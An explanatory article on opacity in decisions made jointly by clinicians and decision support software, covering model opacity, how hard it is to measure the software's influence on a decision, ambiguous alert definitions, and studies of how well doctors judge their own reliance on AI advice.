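# Opacity in decisions made jointly by clinicians and decision support software

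## What are clinical decision support systems, and what does it mean to call one opaque?

A clinical decision support system is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient. Clinicians here are doctors, nurses, pharmacists and anyone else who makes treatment decisions. The software may produce a score, an alert, a label, a marked image, a recommendation or a paragraph of text. Hospitals have used such programs for more than fifty years. In 1971 the University of Leeds introduced one that proposed a cause for acute abdominal pain from the patient's symptoms. It was reportedly correct in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the clinicians.

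The term "clinical decision support" also covers a lot of simpler software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists as examples vaccination reminders, standard sets of orders for a hospital admission and warnings about duplicate tests, alongside programs that propose a diagnosis.

### From fixed rules to language models

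The oldest and simplest systems run on fixed rules. A pharmacist or doctor writes every rule behind the alerts as a condition and a consequence, and the program checks the patient's record against the condition. For example, if a patient already takes the blood thinner warfarin and the clinician orders the antibiotic co-trimoxazole, the program shows a drug interaction alert that warns of bleeding.

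Published scores are nearly as simple. CHA2DS2-VASc estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, female sex and an age of 65 to 74, and two points each for a previous stroke and an age of 75 or over. A 76-year-old woman with high blood pressure scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A doctor can do this on paper, and the software only saves her from having to look up the facts.

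In machine-learned predictors, a training program, not a person, sets the weights, using the records of past patients. Researchers in Ireland, for example, built a web tool that predicts diabetes in pregnancy with a support vector machine, a method that searches for the boundary that best separates patients who developed a condition from those who did not. Most current software that reads medical images uses deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Such a network might outline a suspected nodule on a chest CT scan.

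Large language models produce text in reply to text. A clinician might paste in her notes and ask what could explain a persistent fever. Unlike an alert or a score, the output depends on how she phrases the question.

### Software that advises and software that decides

In principle, a clinician reviews the output of decision support software before it affects a patient's care. Some other medical software acts without this review. For example, an automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the background dose without anyone approving each change.

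American law makes something of this difference. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 takes certain decision support software out of the legal category of medical devices, provided that it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information of the ordinary kind, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Finally, it must enable that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it. The FDA interprets the third condition to mean that software may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision but may not replace or direct the clinician's judgement. (Failing the conditions does not make a program autonomous. An image reader whose marks a radiologist checks still counts as a device.)

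Under the FDA's guidance, for example, the agency does not actively oversee a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does actively oversee a program with the same functions that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Whether software merely advises therefore depends partly on the conditions in which people use it.

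The line can blur further in practice. In 2017 the journalists Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported on a hospital in Mongolia where doctors with little or no training in cancer care used Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked treatments by score without explaining the scores. IBM maintained that Watson only made recommendations, but the doctors followed them nearly 100% of the time. We can't tell from that figure how many of them would have chosen the same treatment unaided, but it is hard to describe this as a specialist weighing the software's opinion.

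### Where model opacity comes from

Model opacity is the inability to understand how software gets from its input to its output. Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, traced it to three sources: a company may keep its method secret, the person looking at the method may lack the technical knowledge to read it, or the method may be too complex for anyone to follow, including its designers. Zhang and Zhang (2023) apply the same three sources to medicine in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*.

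A system can be opaque for one of these reasons without the others. A drug interaction alert uses simple logic, but a hospital that buys its rules from a vendor may have no right to read them. Anyone who can add can follow the stroke score. A research group can publish every parameter of a deep network without helping readers understand how it works.

Zhang and Zhang hold that better regulation and education can reduce the opacity that comes from secrecy and ignorance, whereas complexity is inherent in machine learning. This is largely right, but it overestimates education. A doctor who has learned how neural networks work in general still cannot tell how a particular network reaches its output. Zhang and Zhang also raise a problem that neither remedy addresses. A full mathematical explanation of an output would describe statistical associations, but clinicians want to know about causes.

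Opacity can also be classified by what experts fail to understand. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, take this distinction from Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen. A network has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say, in general, why a given input leads to a given output, and training opacity when they cannot say how the training data produced its parameters.

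Inference opacity comes from size, because a person can hold only a handful of factors in mind and a diagnostic network may have millions. Training opacity comes from the way networks learn. The training program runs the network on a small batch of examples, adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors, and moves on to the next batch, so each adjustment depends on all the earlier batches. Training on the same images in a different order produces different parameters, and developers often keep no record of the order.

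Either kind of opacity can occur without the other. The Leeds program worked with probabilities, and each of its numbers was essentially a count of how often past patients with, say, appendicitis had reported a certain symptom. A program of that type with a million such numbers would have no training opacity, because anyone with the records could recompute any one of them, but nobody could survey enough of them to see why a patient received a particular diagnosis. With a network of only two parameters, someone could follow the whole calculation with a pencil and still be unable to say which past patients determined the parameters' values.

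A radiologist may ask two different questions about a suspicious scan: which part of the image led to the label, and which earlier scans led the network to treat such a patch as suspicious. The second question matters because the training data can contain faults that no inspection of a single output would reveal. Zhang and Zhang describe how developers of nodule detectors depend on CT images that doctors have labelled by hand, because not every patient with a nodule has the biopsy that would settle what it is. Scanners and the standards that doctors apply differ between hospitals. A consistent mistake in the labels passes into the network's parameters, where it is not visible.

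### Explanations and interpretable models

In this field, an explanation is an account that helps a person understand why software gave an output or how it behaves in general. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. The stroke score is interpretable, and so is a short decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions. A tree with ten thousand branches is too large to follow, even if each branch is simple.

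When people cannot follow a model, developers turn to post hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for an output after the model has produced it. Some of these methods are global and describe how a model behaves across all patients. Others are local and explain one output. The heat map (or saliency map) is a local method for images, a coloured overlay that marks the areas that most influenced the result. Hatherley and colleagues describe post hoc methods as working backwards from a model's record of inputs and outputs. That description fits heat maps rather loosely, since many of them draw on the internal workings of the network.

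SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is a local method often used for tables of patient data. It starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that average and this patient's prediction among the patient's features:

prediction for this patient = average prediction + contribution of feature 1 + … + contribution of feature *n*

Suppose a model estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 8% on average and 20% for a particular patient. SHAP might assign +9 points to a high level of lactate in the blood, +5 to age and −2 to a normal blood pressure, which add up to the 12-point difference. The clinician now knows which features moved the prediction and by how much, but not why the model gives lactate that weight or whether 20% is correct.

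Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, objects to post hoc explanations altogether. She argues that an explanation completely faithful to the model would equal the model, making the model itself unnecessary, and that a post hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. Hatherley and colleagues concede that these explanations are approximations, but reply that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false, and that human experts also give explanations that do not match how they reached their judgements.

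Rudin's argument shows that an explanation leaves something out, but not that the omission matters to a clinician treating a patient. That is a question for experiments, and their results so far conflict. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not settle whether to accept an output, because a network can rely on the right patch of lung and still misidentify it.

There would be little reason for post hoc explanation if interpretable models were always as accurate as opaque ones. Zhang and Zhang report a consensus among computer scientists that the best-performing algorithms are the least transparent. Hatherley and colleagues say only that transparent models have struggled to match opaque ones in some complex tasks. The weaker claim is safer, but it leaves a hospital to find out whether its own task is one of these.

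### Opaque to whom?

Opacity is always relative to a person. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a particular person at a particular time when that person cannot know everything about it that bears on whether to trust its result. People who deal with the same software need to know quite different things about it.

The treating clinician has only minutes and mainly needs to know how much weight to give the output for this patient. The FDA recommends that developers tell her which inputs the software requires, which values were missing or unexpected, what data the developers relied on and how the software performed in validation studies. She can then judge whether her patient resembles the people in those studies. Developers could provide all of this information without making the model any less inference-opaque.

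How she can use the information also depends on what she already knows. Ross and Swetlitz spoke to an oncologist in South Korea who used the same Watson program as the doctors in Mongolia. The program sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, citing a study of patients whose cancer had. He noticed the mismatch because he knew the field. A generalist might have missed it, since the recommendation came with a respectable citation.

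Patients need reasons that relate to their own illness and the choices open to them. A list of the software's parameters would not help them, and a doctor who cannot say why the software suggested a diagnosis can explain little to them. Patients may also want to know that software was used. According to Zhang and Zhang, patients generally dislike unexplained AI in diagnosis and treatment, though they accept it for registration and billing.

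The developer can read the code, change an input and run the model again. But she usually does not know what happened on the ward, and she can misunderstand her own product. Zhang and Zhang describe an algorithm that used the cost of a patient's health care to measure how much care the patient needed. Because less money was spent on the care of black patients, the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. An engineer could have followed every step of such a calculation and missed the error of treating cost as a measure of need.

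An investigator looking into a complaint or a death months later wants to know which version of the software was running, what the screen showed and when, whether the clinician opened the explanation, and what the clinician thought beforehand. The developer may be able to help identify the version, but most of the other information was never in the model.

Discussions of opacity in medicine still tend to locate the problem inside the software. Hatherley and colleagues quote Joseph Wadden's definition, in which the black box problem arises when patients and those who care for them cannot understand the reasons for an AI system's decision because they cannot understand the system. In the earlier example of the 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, the software displays a score of 4, and her doctor prescribes a drug to prevent clots. Anyone can check the score, but nobody can tell from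 the record whether the doctor had chosen the drug before seeing it, barely glanced at it, or was inclined against the drug because the patient often falls and then followed the score anyway. The model is not opaque, yet the reasons for the prescription are missing. What remains hidden, then, when we want to understand the final decision rather than the software's output?

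## How can a decision be opaque when the software is fully understood?

In the case of the 76-year-old woman, software turned her record into a score of 4, and her doctor turned that score, together with everything else the doctor knew, into a prescription. These are separate steps, and it helps to write them separately:

*a* = *f*(*x*)

*d* = *g*(*x*, *z*, *a*, *c*)

In the first line, *x* is the recorded data about the patient, *f* is the software's procedure and *a* is its output. In the second, *d* is the decision and *g* is how the clinician reaches it. She can draw on the record and the output, but also on *z*, what only she knows, such as how pale the patient looks or what his daughter mentioned in the corridor. Her working conditions, *c*, also affect the decision. She may treat an alert differently at three in the morning with twelve people waiting than on a quiet afternoon.

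Model opacity concerns *f*, while opacity of the joint decision concerns *g* and the *z* and *c* that went into it. If a company publishes every line of *f*, anyone can recompute *a* for any patient until the next update. But nobody learns anything about *g*, because the published code is the same whether a doctor follows the score or never sees it.

Calling *g* a function is a simplification, because clinicians don't apply an explicit formula and may decide the same case differently on different days.

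### Influence

Influence is the difference between the decision taken with the output and the one the same clinician would have taken without it:

influence = *g*(*x*, *z*, *a*, *c*) − *g*(*x*, *z*, no output, *c*)

If admission to hospital counts as 1 and discharge as 0, an influence of −1 means that the doctor sent home a patient she would have admitted without the output. An influence of 0 means that she would have made the same decision without it.

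A doctor who has seen a patient's score cannot go back and decide without it, so only one of the two decisions happens. Drug researchers have the same problem, since a patient either takes the drug or does not, and they get around it by comparing randomly chosen groups. A hospital could likewise show doctors the score for a random half of its patients and compare the admission rates, but this would give only the score's average effect on admissions. If ten patients were admitted because of the score and ten others were sent home because of it, the average effect would be zero, although the score changed twenty decisions.

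Having the doctor write down her judgement a few minutes before she sees the software's output gives a closer approximation of what she would have decided without it. This also changes the situation a little, since people tend to defend what they have put in writing. Asking her afterwards how the software influenced her is easier, but clinicians' accounts can differ from the influence that experiments measure.

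De Boer and Kudina (2022) point out in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses* that even a purely advisory output suggests a particular way of interpreting the patient's physical state. A doctor who reads "possible sepsis" may ask about chills and look for a rash, and so learn things she would not otherwise have known. Part of *z* then depends on *a*. The formula above misses this effect because it holds *z* fixed, so a full account would have to compare the two courses of events from the moment the output appears.

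### Three doctors and one record

A man comes to the emergency department with chest pain. The hospital uses a published score that estimates the risk of a serious heart problem in the next month, and its protocol advises admission at 15% or more. His score is 12%, and the doctor sends him home. The record contains his test results, the score, the threshold and the discharge, but doctors reasoning in three quite different ways could have produced that same record.

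| Doctor | Decision without the score | Decision with a score of 12% | Response if the score had been 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | Home | Home | Home |
| Defers to the score | Admission | Home | Admission |
| Confirms it independently | Home | Home | Examines him again |

Suppose three doctors would each send the same man home after seeing a risk score of 12%, which is below the threshold for keeping him overnight. The first ignores the score and decides from his history and ECG. The second is uneasy and would have kept him, but defers to the score. The third had already estimated his risk at about 10% and takes the score as confirmation. Each could write "low risk, score 12%" in the notes, so the record would not show how the score affected the decision.

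Only the deferring doctor's decision shows any influence from the software. The last column shows that the other two doctors use the software in very different ways, even though its influence on both their decisions is zero. To describe how a doctor relies on a score, we would need to know what she does across the range of possible scores, and a single patient gives us only one.

The difference between the two doctors matters if, say, the man has a heart attack two days later and the hospital discovers that the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples and the correct score was 20%. The doctor who defers to the score would have admitted him had the sample been right, but the doctor who ignores it would have made the same decision anyway, and the hospital should be asking why its staff disregard the tool. An investigator can't find out which of these happened by recalculating the score.

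### What only the clinician knows

The private knowledge *z* would be a minor problem if clinicians rarely knew anything useful that the software lacked. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* with 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the gut. Doctors there had to decide whom to admit. The usual aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a published formula that adds up points for nine characteristics such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. Scores run from 0 to 23, and patients who score 0 or 1 are safe to send home, according to guidelines.

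Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine characteristics, swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair, and checked the decisions against the patients' outcomes. Admission was the right decision if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was discharged and came back within 30 days. If the doctors had no relevant knowledge beyond the nine inputs, a swap should help about as often as it hurts. Among 1,000 identical pairs, the swap made the decisions worse in 42 and better in only 2. It made no difference in the other 956, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome.

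The doctors did this even though they were less accurate overall than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients had one of the bad outcomes, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the bad outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99%. So a doctor can be less accurate than the software and still know something the software cannot use.

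The doctors may plausibly have known which patients were taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse, do not count towards the score and may be missing from the patient's record. But the test can show only that the doctors as a group had private knowledge, not what it was or whether any particular doctor had looked at the score. The result also rests on 44 informative pairs, although they are very lopsided. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not allow for decisions that affect the outcome. That risk is smaller here because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the urgent procedure.

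Private knowledge also makes it harder for a machine to learn how to advise. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, analyse this as a game between two players who want the same result. In a bandit problem, a player learns by trial and error which option gives the best results. In each round the machine receives some information *x* and makes a recommendation. The human sees the recommendation and her own private information *z*, then chooses an action. Both then see the action and how well it turned out. Their combined rule is *g*(*f*(*x*), *z*), which is close to the account above but leaves out working conditions and lets the human see *x* only through the recommendation.

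Bordt and von Luxburg measure performance by regret, the reward that the players lose over *T* rounds compared with the best available pair of rules. The machine has *N*₁ candidate rules, the human has *N*₂, and there are *K* possible actions. If the players share all their information and know each other's candidate rules, they can keep their expected regret down to

√(2*TK* ln(*N*₁*N*₂)).

With private information or opacity, the regret in the worst case is at least proportional to

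√(*TN*₁).

The important difference is that the second expression loses the logarithm. Suppose the human always follows one fixed rule, and the number of candidate rules for the machine rises from a thousand to a million. The first expression grows by a factor of about 1.4 and the second by a factor of about 32. When everything is shared, the outcome of one round gives information about many rules at once. Otherwise the machine has to try its rules roughly one by one, because it never learns what the human would have done given a different recommendation. The same missing information makes influence unobservable.

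Either obstacle is enough on its own to prevent prediction. In the case with private information but no opacity, the machine has full access to the human's rule but cannot predict her decision because it lacks her private information, *z*. Similarly, someone who knew both *f* and *g* could not explain a decision if nobody had recorded what the clinician knew.

These are worst-case results, and Bordt and von Luxburg show that learning can be much faster under certain assumptions, for example if each player can learn to act well independently of the other. However, the model also makes learning easier by assuming that both players see the result after every round, whereas a hospital may wait months for an outcome or never learn it.

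### An opaque model in a traceable decision

In *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026), Hanhart and Zohar, an ophthalmologist and an education researcher, propose that trainee eye doctors read the image of the retina and record their reading before seeing the software's output. A supervisor would settle any disagreement between the two.

Suppose the trainee records "no diabetic eye disease" and a deep neural network returns "refer". The supervisor looks again, finds a small haemorrhage near the edge of the image and refers the patient. Nobody can explain how the network reached its output. But the record contains the trainee's first judgement, the output and the supervisor's reason, in that order, so a reader can tell what each contributed. If the trainee and the network had agreed, the record would still show that she had reached her judgement unaided, which we could not establish in the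 case of the man with chest pain.

The arrangement has weaknesses. A supervisor who knows which reading came from the software may lean towards it, making her decision a joint one with the same problem. Hiding the source of each reading would help. Trainees might also rush their own reading if they know a second one is coming. Hanhart and Zohar do not report a trial of their proposal, and they accept that it is unsuitable when minutes decide the outcome. However, it does not depend on progress in explaining neural networks.

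### When the label itself is unclear

In the examples so far, the clinician knew what the output meant. Pierce, Sterckx and Van Biesen (2021), however, in *A riddle, wrapped in a mystery, inside an enigma*, describe alerts that look unequivocal but can stand for a variety of conditions. They call this problem a "semantic" black box. It is distinct from model opacity, which they call the mathematical black box.

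The main example is acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Criteria published by an international guideline group, Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), define it mainly by a rise in creatinine (a waste product in the blood) and a fall in urine output. The criteria are public and mathematically simple, but a programmer who turns them into an alert has to make choices that they leave open. The rise in creatinine is measured from a baseline, which could be a measurement from before the hospital stay, the lowest value during the stay or an estimate from a formula. The urine criterion depends on body weight, which could be the measured weight or the ideal weight for someone of that age and sex.

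Even the way a program divides up time can determine whether it raises an alert. One of the urine criteria is an output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour over six hours, or 40 millilitres an hour for a man who weighs 80 kilograms. Suppose he passes 30 millilitres an hour between 3 and 9 in the morning and 80 for the rest of the day. A program that checks the average over every run of six consecutive hours raises an alert. A program that uses fixed six-hour blocks starting at midnight does not, because the average is 55 in each of the first two blocks. A program that averages the whole day also raises no alert, because that average is 67.5.

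Wiersema, Jukarainen and colleagues (2020), in *Different applications of the KDIGO criteria for AKI lead to different incidences*, applied the criteria in 30 ways to a single group of 1,010 intensive care patients. Depending on the method, between 28% and 75% of them had acute kidney injury. Only 44% had a baseline creatinine on file, so the researchers had to estimate it for the rest, but how they handled urine output made a larger difference. They could not run every method on every patient because some data were missing, so some of the spread may come from differences in who was counted, though probably not most of it.

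Software developers have used this freedom. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 interpretations of the condition in publications on automated detection. They also report that 95% of studies of automated detection used creatinine alone, because laboratory values are easier to get from a database than urine output. Yet urine output is a better guide to the patient's prognosis.

A doctor who sees the label "acute kidney injury" therefore cannot tell which version produced it, even if every version is public. She will probably assume the definition she learned. Pierce and colleagues give the example of a patient who has said she does not want dialysis. Her doctors might reasonably place stricter limits on her treatment if the label means she will soon need dialysis, but doing so would be outrageous if it means her urine output has dipped temporarily.

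In a later article, *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues call for "semantic transparency", meaning that users can find out exactly how a program defines its terms and how programmers turned the definitions into code. A vendor could easily provide some of this by printing "creatinine only, baseline estimated" beside the alert. But studies of treatment have also used different definitions, so a doctor who knows exactly which one produced the label may still find that nobody has studied treatment in patients defined that way.

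### Is human expertise any less opaque?

Doctors relied on opaque sources long before they had software. A surgeon who acts on a pathologist's report cannot reconstruct how the pathologist recognised the tumour, and the pathologist may not be able to put it into words. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that depending on experts is a normal condition of knowledge, not a defect. If he is right, it is not obvious why relying on an opaque algorithm should be more worrying than relying on a colleague whose reasoning is also opaque.

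*Rethinking artificial intelligence through a relational lens*, a summary by Margaret Bearman, applies the term "AI interaction" to any occasion when someone uses a technology whose outputs nobody can trace. Bearman and Rola Ajjawi, who study education, point out that much of social life can never be fully explained either, and conclude that students should learn to work with opacity. An example from medicine supports this view. Pierce and colleagues recall that citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew why it worked.

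Hanhart and Zohar agree that human expertise is opaque, but argue that clinical diagnosis differs from other professional work because a colleague can answer questions and bear responsibility. A radiologist who cannot say why a nodule looks malignant can still discuss it and defend her opinion. They cite Lebovitz and colleagues' ethnographic study of radiologists in three departments of a teaching hospital. The radiologists in only one department worked through their disagreements with the software. Those in the other two accepted its output without scrutiny or dismissed it.

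This evidence does not quite support the argument. According to Hanhart and Zohar themselves, the successful department had more material to check. Its radiologists read chest CT scans, so they could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and look up earlier images, whereas a single X-ray of a hand offered almost nothing to check. Their software was no better at answering questions. Independent evidence about the patient helped them, and a doctor given a colleague's unexplained opinion needs such evidence just as much. A colleague's answer may also be made up afterwards, as Hatherley and co-authors observed of human experts. Responsibility is a real difference between a colleague and software, but knowing whom to blame for an opinion does not explain how that person reached it.

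Hanhart and Zohar next argue that a radiologist's mistakes come from her own tiredness and blind spots, while a model's mistakes fall on whole groups of patients in every hospital that runs it. The algorithm that used cost as a measure of need is a good example. Their other example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals across the United States have used and which missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside evaluation. That figure is an overall miss rate and does not show that the misses were concentrated in any group. Human errors can also be systematic, since doctors learn from the same textbooks and teachers. A systematic error in software is in one way easier to expose, because a hospital can run the same software on thousands of old cases but cannot retest a radiologist who has retired.

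Hanhart and Zohar's remaining argument is that a model's average performance across a population does not justify relying on its output for one patient, because good average performance does not guarantee that the software has classified that patient correctly. It doesn't, but a guarantee is a very demanding standard. Take IDx-DR, a program that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a doctor's review. In its main trial it detected 87.2% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. If 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease, about 1.5% of those with a negative result will have it. If 30% do, the figure is about 5.7%. A doctor can learn a good deal about her patient from either figure, provided that the patient resembles the people in the trial. Hanhart and Zohar are right to insist on that condition, but it also applies to human experts,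 whose reputations rest on other people's cases too. Pierce and colleagues go further, arguing that accuracy is sufficient justification for treating today's patient and that the main reason to want causal explanations is to improve care for future patients.

Hanhart and Zohar also mention that a doctor usually consults a colleague when she is in doubt, whereas software often delivers an output on every case before she has formed a view. Their article gives this difference less attention, but it may matter more for joint decisions. A record of her request for a second opinion shows a later reader what she was unsure about, and so something about her first judgement, but an unrequested score does not. This difference comes from how hospitals use software rather than from the software itself, and a hospital could set up a program to wait until someone asks.

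## Do clinicians know how much the software influenced them?

If a hospital asks a doctor whether a software score changed her decision, her answer is useful only if she can tell. Long before hospitals had such software, psychologists had reasons to doubt that people can tell what influenced their decisions. To check her answer, researchers need a separate measure of the software's influence.

### Explaining one's own choices

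In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people explained their own behaviour. In one of them, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their choices instead of observing them. The inference rests on general ideas about what would make such a choice sensible, much as a stranger's would.

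In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated an effect they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had turned down. People noticed about a quarter of the swaps at most. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected, and some cited details that only that face had.

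Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978 that some of these experiments tested people on something they had no way of knowing. The effect of an item's position shows up only when someone compares many shoppers, and a single shopper can't know what she would have picked from a different arrangement. On this view, she misses the effect more because she lacks data than because she lacks insight. A doctor who sees the software's score before forming an opinion likewise can't know what she would have concluded without it.

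It is unclear how much of this applies to experts. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of the stockings, whereas a doctor usually has good reasons for a treatment and has trained for years to state them. This should protect her when the facts clearly favour one option. When several options are defensible, the software's output can determine which one she chooses even though every reason she gives is true. In the research on judgement that Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed in 1971, which included studies of professionals, people tended to overstate the weight they gave to minor facts and understate their reliance on a few major ones.

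Unlike the position of a pair of stockings, a score on a screen is something the doctor knows is there and may well suspect matters. She would still have to judge how much it mattered, which is harder.

### Prescribing for sepsis

Doctors treat sepsis with fluid through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient, which leaves doctors a lot of room for judgement. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured how advice changes these prescriptions. 86 intensive care doctors each worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressors for the next hour.

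The advice came from the AI Clinician, a program that learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients which doses tended to precede good outcomes. Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In one, the doctor saw only the patient's data. In each of the others, the doctor also saw either the range of doses other doctors had given similar patients, the program's suggested doses, or the suggested doses with an explanation listing the five features that best matched the patient to the program's category.

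The researchers compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient, some with advice and some without. If doctors without advice gave a man an average of 200 millilitres of fluid an hour and those who saw the program's suggestion gave him 290, the shift was 90. The measure ignores direction, so the shift would also be 90 if the second group gave him 110. The average shifts were as follows.

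| What the doctor saw besides the patient's data | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts with AI advice were statistically significant, but those with other doctors' doses were not. This is weaker evidence than it seems that doctors follow software more readily than colleagues, because 70 and 90 are close together compared with the spread in the results. The doctors also saw colleagues' doses as a range on a chart but the program's dose as a single number, which is easier to follow. The explanation increased neither the shift nor the time doctors took, which was about 80 seconds a case in every condition.

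Afterwards the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average rating of 2.22, and senior doctors gave 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor's doses matched the explained suggestions. The doctors also thought it fairly unlikely that they would use such a system (2.55 and 2.16 on a similar scale), although as a group they had just changed their prescriptions in response to one.

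Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of judging explanations by what doctors report about them. That seems right, but the result does not show that the doctors misjudged their own decisions. The doctors rated whether the explanations were useful, and a doctor might rate one highly because it revealed that the program had relied on the wrong information, then prescribe a different dose. The researchers also compared these ratings with the distance between the doctor's dose and the program's. This distance is zero for a doctor who would have chosen the same dose anyway, even though the program did not influence her. A group of doctors who knew exactly how much the program had influenced them could therefore have produced the same lack of correlation.

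Before the experiment, the doctors had also answered four questions about their attitude to AI. Enthusiasts did not follow the suggestions significantly more closely than sceptics. This finding may not hold up, because *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a later scoping review of 45 studies, concludes that clinicians' attitudes predict how often they accept AI recommendations. The correlation among the 86 doctors was very small but in the same direction.

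### Rejecting advice and still moving towards it

The same team then observed 38 doctors in a mock intensive care ward at Imperial College London, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) covers the 19 doctors whose gaze the tracking glasses could follow. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) gives the treatment decisions of all 38.

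Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor before seeing any advice. A screen then showed recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor prescribed again. The researchers had invented the recommendations. Four were safe and two were dangerous, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. Finally, the doctor said whether she would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

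The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract of the 2025 paper reports 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. A senior colleague would probably have stopped it, though the experiment did not test this. Doctors with less than five years' experience asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the others.

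Because the doctors had recorded a first judgement, Festor and colleagues could calculate how far each of them moved towards the advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A result of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. This measures influence as a share of the disagreement rather than as the difference between two decisions. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, which is surprising because the doctors said they would stop many of the unsafe ones.

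The two results are compatible. Suppose that a doctor first prescribes 0.10 micrograms of vasopressor, the software recommends a dangerous 0.60, and she settles on 0.15. Her influence score is 0.05/0.50 = 0.1. She would stop the recommendation and could truthfully write in the notes that she had rejected it, but her own dose has gone up by half. On average, vasopressor doses shifted by 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, probably because the unsafe doses were much further from what doctors normally give. Fluid doses showed the opposite pattern, shifting by 40 millilitres an hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice.

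This suggests that a doctor's statement that she rejected an output is a poor guide to whether it influenced her. But the evidence is limited. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who also asked for help, so many of them may have known they were uncertain. They changed at least one dose in 46% of cases, but some of these changes may have been second thoughts. No group prescribed twice without seeing advice in between, so the effect of second thoughts can't be separated from the effect of the advice. The formula is also undefined when the doctor's first dose equals the recommended one, because it would divide by zero.

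### Where the doctors looked

The 19 doctors with usable recordings looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also did not go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient more often after unsafe advice.

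Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors did not investigate why the advice might be wrong. The doctors may not have needed to, because they had examined the patient a few minutes earlier and an experienced doctor can recognise a dose that is far too high from memory. The explanations would not have helped much, because the researchers used the same ones for the safe and unsafe versions of each case. With so few doctors, the study could also easily have missed a real difference.

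The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, far more favourably than in the earlier study. But for each of the four kinds of explanation, the rating did not correlate with how often a doctor had looked at it. Nagendran and colleagues see this as further evidence against relying on self-reports. It is some evidence, but the number of looks is not a good measure of usefulness, because a clear chart may need only a glance while a muddled paragraph needs several readings.

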